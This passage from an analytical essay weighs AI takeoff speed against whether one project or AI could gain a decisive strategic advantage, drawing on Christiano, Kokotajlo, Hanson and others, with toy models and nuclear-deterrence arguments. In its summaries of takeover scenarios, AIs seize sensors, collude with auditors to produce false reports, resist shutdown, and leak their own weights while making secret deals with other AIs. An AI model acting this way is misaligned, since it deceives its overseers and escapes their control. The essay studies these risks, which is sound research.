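| $50 billion | 300-fold | 8.2 | 2,400-fold |
| $100 billion | 150-fold | 7.2 | 1,200-fold |

The largest developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so the factor they need has fallen from the thousands to the hundreds. This greatly weakens Christiano's original objection, though a project that relies on repeated doubling still has more than half of its doublings left. The multiplication also makes the project's position look better than it is, because much of an AI developer's budget goes to other companies for chips, buildings and electricity, and those companies can raise their prices or sell to the developer's rivals.

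The table also assumes that nobody else improves, which Hanson disputes. Suppose a project with $100 billion a year doubles its productivity every month. If the rest of the world doesn't improve, the project reaches an eighth of the rest of the world's output in a little over seven months. If the rest of the world buys or copies enough improvements to double its own productivity every two months, the project needs more than 14 months. If the rest of the world doubles every 38 days, the project needs three years. By then it would be about 70 billion times as productive as when it started, so physical limits would almost certainly have stopped it first. If the rest of the world also doubles every month, the project never reaches an eighth of its output. The spread of improvements can add any number of doublings to what the project needs, so it can outweigh even a hundredfold larger budget,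 which saves fewer than seven.

A bigger budget also gives a project no advantage over a rival whose budget has grown just as much. If two companies each spend $100 billion a year, both need a 150-fold rise, and which one gets there first depends on how long a lead one has over the other.

### Whether the whole economy is the right comparison

The reader who told Christiano that dominating the world's armed forces might be enough now has a stronger numerical case. In 2014, a 1,000-fold rise would have turned $1 billion into the equivalent of $1 trillion, when the world's militaries spent about $1.8 trillion a year. They now spend a little under $3 trillion, which a project with $100 billion could match with less than a 30-fold rise. But a project that matched their spending would not necessarily have an army. Christiano pointed out that war also takes large investments in people and equipment,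 and that AI looks better suited to producing things than to fighting.

The same reader suggested that a project could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano thought governments would be much more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than the company would be to rob the world without serious consequences. Another reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases that killed their opponents. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. If he is right, the project's own output could be a poor measure of its power, because its allies would supply most of the resources.

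Christiano thought the most realistic way for a small company to win was through a sudden change in what is valuable. If the capacity to do AI research jumped from a small share of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, partly because the change would have to surprise investors, who would otherwise bid up the price of AI companies and fund competitors beforehand. The growth in AI budgets since 2014 suggests that investors have anticipated at least some of the change.

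Another reply to Hanson's argument from trade is that a project can keep its innovations for its own use instead of selling them. One of Grace's readers imagined becoming 10,000 times better at building houses and then building only his own. The local economy would not grow, because he had sold nothing. He suggested that a superintelligence would be like a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders couldn't see. Hanson's reply about lost income is strongest while the project still needs to buy chips and electricity from outsiders, though even then an investor willing to fund years of losses could weaken it.

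Grace notes, however, that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than all of humanity without forming a single power, because different people and organizations might control them. She thinks this is what usually happens with new technology. One developer's model could then do most of the world's work while its users pursued their own conflicting aims, as long as neither the developer nor the AI itself overrode them.

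### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano now speaks much more about near-term danger. He opened the Hinton Lectures on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. This danger differs from one company dominating the others, since AIs could take over from several companies at once.

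A week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

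These forecasts are about when superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it would be, so they don't show whether he still expects a slow takeoff by his own economic test. He spoke of a possible "rapid intelligence explosion", but in 2021 he had already described research speeding up at ever shorter intervals, so the phrase alone is not evidence that he has changed his mind about takeoff speed.

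His policy advice does bear on whether advances would be shared. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He said such improvements spread easily in normal times, and thieves could take them quickly. He thought better security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. Without it, a developer that slowed down for safety could lose its models or methods to an adversary that kept going. So the leaks that make it hard for one project to get far ahead would also make it risky for the leader to stop.

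## The view that gradual progress could still put one project in control

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that there could still be a single winner even if progress is gradual and leaks keep rivals close behind the leader. For the sake of argument, he accepted a claim he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take control of the world. He later withdrew his main argument, which had confused the two measures of a lead.

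Kokotajlo worried that the leading project's AI might have goals of its own and conquer the world itself. He didn't expect a group of humans to do so. A project that controlled its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

### From 30 years to a few months

Kokotajlo begins by comparing the military strength of countries at different levels of technology, using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that if countries had such ratings for winning wars, Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He says he is no historian, but he is fairly confident that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

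If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years (under four months) when it is a hundred times faster. But no country got 30 years ahead in that era, so Kokotajlo has to explain why an AI project could get 0.3 to 3 years ahead. He argues that the things that erode a lead would not speed up along with research.

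Leaks and spying depend on people getting into organizations, which would still employ people, so Kokotajlo expects leaks to become only a little more common even if research runs a hundred times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. Britain, by contrast, tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy is much leakier than one company, and that Britain's imitators had decades to copy it.

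He also doubts that the need for money would force the leader to share. DeepMind's parent company had covered its losses for years, and he thought investors or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. This is less convincing, because in a booming economy its competitors' budgets would be growing quickly. If the budgets started out equal and the competitors' doubled every year while the secretive project's stayed flat, it would have an eighth of their budget after three years. A government could avoid this problem by using tax revenue from the boom to fund a secret project, and a company could avoid it by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as the leading developers already do.

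In Kokotajlo's example, the leading companies stop publishing, and one of them starts a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. By then, he says, progress is so fast that six months is like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. His own multipliers imply 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is well short of the 30 years he considers enough.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

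Kokotajlo supports the argument with a simple model in which each project can publish or hoard the ideas it discovers. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore finds new ones fastest and pulls further ahead of the next project, even though the other projects together discover more. This was his answer to people who said that a winner would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

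In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained his mistake. The model shows a lead growing in ideas, but his argument depended on a lead in years. When everyone's research speeds up, a rival needs less time to match the same number of hoarded ideas. If all projects hoarded everything, the leader's time lead would at least stay fixed, like the three-second delay between the two cars on the motorway ramp. But he thinks it more realistic that many ideas are public. In his example, the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public sources. This is like the front car getting 90% of its acceleration from a strong wind that blows on both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the delay shrinks dramatically.

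Suppose each project gains 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If research then speeds up tenfold, each project gains 100 ideas a year, and 30 ideas become a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need a lead of 300 ideas. Gaining the additional 270 would take at least 27 years, because only 10 of its 100 new ideas each year are its own. Kokotajlo had pointed out that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today, but even a three-year lead from before the speed-up is only a tenth of the lead his argument requires after it.

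One reader thought the correction changed only the size of the numbers, because a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive lead. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his argument now supported "something close to the opposite conclusion". The more widely projects share progress, the more a general speed-up shortens the leader's lead in time.

He still thought a single winner was possible. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to win. He also noted that Christiano accepted the possibility for a major country, though not for a company. Christiano had said that a world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated.

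Another reader asked whether the ability to take over would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said he would like to see a better model based on ideas. The question matters because a speed-up can shorten the leader's time lead while widening its capability gap.

### What a speed-up does to each kind of lead

The following toy model, which is not Kokotajlo's, tracks both. Its numbers are only illustrative. One unit of capability is a year of the leader's progress at normal speed, so the leader advances by *g* = 1 a year. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, the gap between them would widen by *D* a year. But the follower copies the leader, hires its staff and reads what it publishes, which narrows the gap by *c* times its size each year.

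Now suppose that research runs *k* times faster and this catching up runs *k*^*a* times faster. If *a* = 0, catch-up doesn't speed up at all. If *a* = 1, it speeds up as much as research does. The capability gap *G* changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *kD* − *k*^*a* × *cG*

and stops changing when the two terms are equal:

steady capability gap = (*D*/*c*) × *k*^(1−*a*)

Both projects then advance by *kg* a year, so the follower's delay is the gap divided by *kg*:

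steady time lead = (*D*/*cg*) × *k*^(−*a*)

With *D* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the results are as follows.

| Research speed | Catch-up speed | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 10 times | Normal (*a* = 0) | 5 | 6 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 times (*a* = 0.5) | 1.6 | 58 days |
| 10 times | 10 times (*a* = 1) | 0.5 | 18 days |
| 100 times | Normal (*a* = 0) | 50 | 6 months |
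| 100 times | 10 times (*a* = 0.5) | 5 | 18 days |
| 100 times | 100 times (*a* = 1) | 0.5 | 2 days |

For any *a* between 0 and 1, faster research never narrows the steady capability gap and never lengthens the steady time lead. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about who ends up in charge, if they disagree about which of the two measures power depends on. Those who think it depends on the gap will expect faster research to favor the leader unless catch-up fully keeps pace, while those who think it depends on the time lead will expect faster research to make no difference or to hurt the leader.

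Kokotajlo's claim about leaks implies that *a* is close to zero. One reason to agree, given by a reader of his review, is that leaking and spying are largely social activities, so they might lag further behind technology in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations, when the rest of society had time to speed up too. Kokotajlo thought this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of time leads. However, AI might help a thief understand stolen code, which would raise *a*.

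The speed-up needed for a given gap depends heavily on *a*. Suppose a unit is worth a year of industrial-era progress, and Kokotajlo is right that a lead of 30 such years is enough for conquest. A 60-fold speed-up eventually produces that gap if *a* = 0, but it takes a 3,600-fold speed-up if *a* = 0.5, and no speed-up is enough if *a* = 1. The gap also depends on how much progress is public. In Kokotajlo's case, where 90% of the leader's new ideas are available to everyone, *D* can be at most 0.1, so every gap and time lead in the table would fall to a fifth of its value or less.

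A short takeoff may also end before the gap reaches its steady size. The next table shows what happens if research suddenly becomes ten times faster but catch-up doesn't speed up.

| Time since the speed-up | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 0.5 | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 3.6 months |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 4.7 months |
| 2 years | 4.4 | 5.5 months |

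The time lead drops from six months to about one as soon as the speed-up starts, because the follower's research is ten times faster too. It then recovers as the gap between leader and follower widens. If takeoff ends after three months, the gap is three times its original size rather than ten, and the time lead is less than half what it was. Even with research running a hundred times faster, the gap takes about 11 months to reach 30. So at a given research speed, a shorter takeoff leaves the leader with a smaller advantage.

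The model assumes that AI speeds up both projects' research equally. If the leader's better AI gives it a larger speedup, the gap will grow faster than in the model.

### How large a lead would be decisive

We can't tell from the model how large a lead a project would need to take control. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the one before, a one-generation lead may never be enough to dominate a rival. The leader might need to be at the 30th generation while its rival was still at the 15th.

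The American nuclear monopoly is the closest thing to a historical test. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano judges that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive, and that any other technology would have required a much longer lead. He guesses that two years would not have been enough. Several commenters disagreed that even four years was enough. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs, and it would have had to deliver them in slow aircraft that Soviet jets might have shot down. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. Some American planners thought the Soviet Union would need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb, so they didn't know how soon their advantage would end. The Soviet Union was confident enough to blockade Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb.

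A technological lead is worth much less until its holder has built the weapons. Kokotajlo's historical comparison obscures this because he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built. An AI project with 30 years' worth of extra ideas would first have to build factories or get control of someone else's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If robotics progresses slowly, even very capable AI might not produce them quickly. By contrast, a project can copy finished software almost at once, so one that could win by hacking or persuasion would need a much shorter lead than one that had to build an air force.

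Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for the leader in AI. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if its rivals can still retaliate after a first strike. A country with much better AI might win proxy wars, and the United States probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. But the loser of the race could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

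To remove that protection, the leader would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment explained why this is hard in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, with no chance to test the attack beforehand. Many nuclear theorists think the damage would be unacceptable even if only a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through. Others see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so one government might be tempted to use a lead that another would consider useless. Economic superiority alone doesn't guarantee control either. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, and they still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do.

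Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than threatened countries can adapt. A very fast takeoff could therefore open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". But these countries wouldn't necessarily need equally good AI to protect themselves, because they could build decoys or drive their missile launchers faster. In the terms of the toy model, a follower might keep its deterrent without closing the capability gap.

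Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large enough gap would defeat such measures by changing what they cost. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm a missile defense for a tenth of what its enemy spends. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leader's interceptors might cost only $100,000 each. The other country would then spend ten dollars on new missiles for every dollar the leader spent on stopping them. Pimpale's forecast is more modest than this example. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, so an interceptor would cost as much as the missile it stops. He assumes the lagging country's costs don't fall, which is reasonable if it has no good AI but much less so if it is a few months behind.

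*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore treats nuclear weapons mainly as a way to buy time. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 long-range missile, and many times more for a modern missile that accelerates faster. The US government estimates, optimistically, that its planned Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build. China could use that time to strengthen its deterrent with its own AI, so the essay concludes that an American lead probably wouldn't be decisive against it. The lead could still be decisive against Russia, which has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might eventually become too weak economically to resist. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overpower.

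The difference between the two kinds of lead matters most for construction time. Suppose the leader has a time lead of six months and needs three years to build a missile shield. After six months, its rival has AI as good as the leader had when building began, and two and a half years left to find a way past the shield. If AI cut the construction time to two months, the leader would finish four months before its rival reached that level. But if the leader's time lead were only 18 days, the rival would still have six weeks before the shield was finished.

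The lead a project needs also depends on how much it is willing to lose. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI could copy itself to many places and restore itself from backups after a war, so it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed. A democratic government that cares about its citizens would need a far larger advantage before taking that risk. A rogue AI might therefore find a smaller lead decisive than its developers would.

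Weaker projects could also join forces against the leader. Suppose that pooling their research halves *D* and doubles *c* in the toy model. The leader's steady capability gap and time lead would both fall to a quarter of what they were, so a six-month lead would become about six and a half weeks. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI progress depends on a few unusually smart people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as one project with a decisive advantage. His first reply is weaker now, because AI progress also depends on enormous quantities of chips, which allies can pool or refuse to sell. His second is true by definition, but most people who worry about a single winner are not thinking of power that many companies or countries hold jointly. A large coalition would have trouble keeping secrets, though,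 and the leader could use whatever leaked.

These obstacles all concern a leader that attacks other countries from outside. Kokotajlo was thinking more of a company that gains control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AIs have taken over the company. The company wouldn't need to build an arsenal, because the government already has one, and nuclear deterrence wouldn't protect the government from a company on its own territory. The company's lead over foreign rivals would matter less than its lead over the officials supposed to supervise it.

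Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the faster AI improves, the less time developers have to make sure they can control it. A very rapid takeoff might give one project a large enough lead for world domination but leave no human able to use that lead.

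## Scenario tables and models that let the variables vary separately

Bostrom pairs a fast takeoff with a single winner. Hanson pairs very fast growth with widely shared power, and Kokotajlo pairs gradual progress with one project in control. A single scale from fast to slow can't capture these differences, so several people have tried to replace it with separate questions.

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay asked how large a lead a project would need for a decisive strategic advantage, and how much time people will have to solve the hard problems of alignment. The commenter wanted each answer in both calendar time and doublings of the economy. The unit matters because a six-month lead is about a fiftieth of a doubling at today's growth rate, but six doublings if the economy doubles every month.

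The commenter's imaginary forecaster Alice expects faster growth and a large advantage for whoever is first, but thinks people will find it fairly easy to control their AI. Her view is "fast" on the lead. On the time available for alignment, it is fast when measured in calendar time, because everything happens quickly, but slow when measured in doublings, because people will get a lot done in each one. A second forecaster, Bob, expects little acceleration for decades, until one AI crosses a threshold and rapidly gets out of control. His view is fast on the lead and slow on the time available. Someone replied that the question about time is actually several questions, since each safety task has its own starting point and deadline.

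*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, sets out five views on four questions.

| View | Big changes to the world before the critical level of AI? | Intelligence explosion? | Sudden jump by one project? | One project far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
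| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Eric Drexler thinks AI will consist of many separate services, which might improve one another without any single AI improving itself. The question marks are Rice's. He wasn't sure how Hanson's forecast differed from Christiano's, since Hanson also expected an AI economy to grow much faster than today's.

None of the columns covers how long takeoff lasts. Rice considered adding calendar time and economic growth as points of comparison, but he didn't think the real disagreement was about either. The last two columns also overlap. Rice defines a jump as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, so a project that makes a jump is already far ahead. Only Kokotajlo's row separates the two, and Rice found that row odd. He thought a project that gained a decisive advantage without a large lead in AI could probably produce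 a jump soon afterwards.

### Seven takeover stories

Stories about AI takeover can be sorted in the same way. Seven were prominent by 2021, and in each, AIs with goals that most people would reject end up making the most important decisions about the future.

| Story | What happens | Takeoff | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | Unipolar |
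| Flash Economy | Several AIs take over production within months and divide up the Earth | Fast | Multipolar |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | One AI among many gradually pulls ahead | Slow | Unipolar |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Many AIs pursue crude targets, such as fewer reported crimes, and people slowly lose control | Slow | Multipolar |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Many AIs that have learned to seek influence take power during a crisis | Slow | Multipolar |
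| Another (outer) alignment failure story | AIs learn to make things look good to people, and finally seize the sensors people rely on | Slow | Multipolar |
| Production Web | Automated companies maximize output until they use up what people need to live | Slow | Multipolar |

"Fast" here means that capabilities jump far above their earlier trend in a very short period, so the column mixes speed with continuity. Kokotajlo's story counts as slow even though AI progresses much faster in it than it does today.

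Flash Economy and Kokotajlo's story are the two mixed cases. The researcher Andrew Critch describes Flash Economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A company gives away software that can negotiate business deals by itself, and within two months other developers have used it to set up dozens of automated organizations. By day 150, these organizations have deals with almost every major company. They provide free goods and build houses, which makes most people reluctant to oppose them. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories and agree to split it into three sectors to avoid conflict. The factories eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

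Power stays divided in this story largely because the company gave its software away. If it had kept the software secret, the same rapid takeoff might have had a single winner.

Kokotajlo's story begins with many AIs at work throughout the economy. One of them buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls further ahead until it can defeat all the others.

### What the count measures

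Speed and polarity seem weakly linked in the seven stories. One of the two fast stories has a single winner, compared with one of the five slow ones. The standard correlation for a two-by-two table runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that speed doesn't help predict polarity. Here it is (1 × 4 − 1 × 1) ÷ √(2 × 5 × 2 × 5) = 0.3, but the result depends on what counts as a separate story.

| How to count | Fast, unipolar | Fast, multipolar | Slow, unipolar | Slow, multipolar | Correlation |
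|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Two versions of brain in a box | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Flash Economy as part of Production Web | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Christiano's three stories as one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |

All of these are defensible. In one version of Brain in a box, the AI pursues a badly chosen goal that its developers trained it on, and in another it picks up an unrelated goal during training. Critch presents Flash Economy as version 1d of Production Web. Christiano wrote three of the four slow multipolar stories, so that box is full partly because he writes a lot and expects that kind of future.

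People don't write these stories at random, so a longer list wouldn't solve the problem. Kokotajlo wrote his as a counterexample to the view that gradual progress rules out a single winner. Critch drew a grid of speed against polarity and wrote stories only for the two multipolar boxes, because he wanted to show that competition among many parties could be disastrous at either speed. The mixed cases are good evidence that these combinations are coherent, but not that they are common. More are easy to invent. For example, a slow takeoff could have a single winner without a large research lead if one AI could manipulate anyone.

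Detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports skeptics' complaint that a scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

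Weighting the stories by probability would be better than counting them. Around 2021, AI safety and governance researchers estimated how likely different scenarios were, assuming an existential catastrophe from AI had happened. On average, they gave 16% to some version of "brain in a box", 18% to part 1 of "What failure looks like" and 16% to part 2. The two slow multipolar stories together therefore got about twice as much weight as the fast unipolar one. But the options included neither a fast multipolar nor a slow unipolar scenario, so we can't tell from the answers how strongly the researchers thought speed and polarity were linked.

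Another approach is to list every combination of conditions and have experts rate each condition. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed and diffusion. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which makes about 15 million combinations. Experts rated the likelihood and impact of every condition. Kilian and colleagues then scored pairs of conditions, such as a fast takeoff and the current approach to AI, by averaging the separate ratings. A 2 and a 4 gave a 3, whether or not the two conditions tend to occur together. To measure whether they do, the study would have needed to ask experts how likely one condition was if the other held.

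### Competition in slow disasters, capability in fast ones

The fast and slow stories also depend on different assumptions about people and AI. In a brain-in-a-box takeover, an AI that controls almost nothing defeats the whole world before anyone can respond. Companies don't have to be racing for this to happen, since one decision to build or release the AI is enough. But the AI has to be extraordinarily capable, probably at persuasion and hacking, because it must take over factories and weapons that belong to others.

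In the slow stories, people go on deploying misaligned AIs for years, often after some of them have misbehaved. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", for instance, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. The writer has to explain why nobody stops, and the usual explanation is that companies and countries that hold back lose money or power to competitors that don't. But the AIs can be less capable than in the fast stories, since they already run much of the economy when they turn against people. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", they don't need any ability to seize power, because people keep handing it to them.

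Competitive pressure thus explains the loss of control in slow stories, as extreme capability does in fast ones. The pressure has to be especially strong in Production Web, where people can see for years that they are losing control and still don't stop. The mixed cases need some of each factor. The AIs in Flash Economy can't take over on the day of their release, so they need people to leave them alone for a while, which people do because the benefits are so large. The winner in Kokotajlo's story has to beat other advanced AIs, so it needs almost as much capability as a brain in a box, though it starts with far more resources.

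Slow disasters also require misbehavior to be moderately hard to fix. There would be no disaster if quick fixes always worked, and if they never worked, early accidents would probably be so common that people would stop. The danger arises when fixes work well enough to reassure everyone until the AIs become too capable for the fixes to work. The difficulty of fixing misbehavior hardly matters in a very fast takeoff, because nobody has time to try a series of fixes.

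The slow stories are therefore only as plausible as the idea that people would keep using a visibly dangerous technology. One reason to doubt this is that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't use nuclear weapons in every war where they would have given a temporary advantage. But the world kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. AI will be more like fossil fuels if the profits come long before the damage and most of the damage falls on other people.

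Takeover stories could easily give the false impression that slow takeoffs tend to come with fiercer competition, because the stories are all about disasters. Suppose speed and competition are unrelated, fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and strong and weak competition are equally likely. Suppose also that disaster follows whenever takeoff is fast or competition is strong. Then three of the four combinations end in disaster. Among the disasters, competition is strong in all of the slow ones and half of the fast ones, which gives a correlation of −0.5 between fast takeoff and strong competition, even though the correlation across all possible futures is zero.

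### Arrows between speed and concentration

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents an influence diagram meant to connect the variables more systematically, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each box is a hypothesis, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first hypothesis changes the probability of the second, though it doesn't necessarily cause it. The software version lets users assign probabilities to the boxes.

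In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which explains the takeoff part, the project's researchers ask separately whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether capabilities will jump, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether advanced AI will be "distributed" among many comparably powerful systems. On their reading, Christiano, Hanson and a typical skeptic all expect distributed AI, but the skeptic expects far slower growth than the other two, with the economy taking years or longer to double. Only Yudkowsky expects concentrated AI, and only he expects a capability jump that doesn't come from self-improvement.

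Four of the influences on concentration don't depend much on speed. If capabilities jump suddenly, one project will presumably make the jump first, so the researchers initially assume a single leader. If progress is smooth, high fixed costs could still keep most competitors out. Concentration is less likely if AIs can easily trade knowledge and improvements to their code, as in Yudkowsky's global takeoff. It is more likely if extra hardware brings large gains, because the leader can spend its profits on more hardware and extend its lead.

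Three other influences do depend on speed:

- **Imitation.** Followers can catch up if copying a successful project is easier than inventing something new. In a fast takeoff, the leader may make new advances before they can copy the old ones.
- **Secrecy.** A project has more reason to keep an improvement to itself if it can use it to make rapid further progress. A race may increase secrecy too.
- **Absorbing rivals.** The leader may buy, merge with or eliminate weaker projects. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the researchers argue that faster growth makes this more likely by widening the gap between the leader and everyone else.

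Takeoff speed does not directly affect concentration. If copying, trade and everything else accelerated as much as research, even an intelligence explosion might not let any project pull ahead. The researchers still expect a faster takeoff to make AI more concentrated, by a highly uncertain amount, because they think AI development will speed up more than the rest of society. Kokotajlo made a similar assumption about leaks and spying.

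Factors that don't depend on takeoff speed can still make speed and concentration correlated. In the diagram, the difficulty of improving AI at around human level affects economic growth, the gains from extra hardware and the number of breakthroughs still needed. The number of breakthroughs in turn affects the chance of a sudden jump. If improvement is easy, takeoff will probably be faster and AI more concentrated.

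For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, there is an 80% chance of a fast takeoff and, independently, a 60% chance of concentrated AI. If it is hard, both chances are 20%. A forecaster who learns that takeoff will be fast should raise her probability of concentrated AI from 40% to 52%. But slowing takeoff by decree would leave the probability at 40%.

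Later in the diagram, the researchers consider whether the leader could take over just by growing until it produced half of the world's output. They compare the time this would take with the length of its lead. A project that starts with a thousandth of the world economy needs about ten doublings if the rest of the economy doesn't grow, so it would need a lead of ten months if it doubled every month, or ten weeks if it doubled every week. A faster takeoff therefore makes a given lead more valuable, provided the lead survives. The user also has to estimate how much of the lead would survive, which was the subject of Kokotajlo's correction. The researchers treat half of world output as an upper limit on what a project needs, because people such as Hitler have taken over countries by political manipulation without first owning most of the economy.

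The diagram can't represent every combination, because it mostly treats an AI's intelligence, capabilities and economic usefulness as one variable. To show how these could diverge, the researchers imagine a larger language model that gets 99.9% on a test where its predecessor got 99%. If the new model could plan a year ahead instead of a day, it might be able to run companies when the old one could do little more than write news articles, even though the improvement in test score might look like ordinary progress.

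Simpler models can also let the variables vary separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, treats the length of takeoff and the follower's lag as separate inputs. The basic case has an 18-month takeoff and a six-month lag, and an appendix repeats the main results for a 36-month takeoff. If the lag is still six months, it is a sixth of the takeoff instead of a third. The model's user has to judge from other evidence whether the lag would stay at six months.

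### A fast takeoff with close rivals

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) belongs in the same box as Flash Economy, and adding this newer story to the seven would halve the correlation to 0.15. It is a variation on the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company called OpenBrain dominates American AI. The new version keeps the same dates and a fast takeoff, but OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, also now fights back when people try to shut it down.

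The number of projects changes several times within a year. The Chinese company catches up by stealing OpenBrain's models twice, the second time with Agent-4's secret help. OpenBrain's two American rivals merge, and the president then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company. Agent-4 leaks its own trained parameters so that any government with enough chips can run it, and more than a dozen countries start to use it. By December 2027, Agent-4, a Chinese AI and an American AI are negotiating. They secretly agree to divide up space and to build another AI that will enforce the deal. A year later, that AI runs on most of the world's AI chips. This outcome is hard to classify as unipolar or multipolar, because one system enforces the rules on behalf of three parties.

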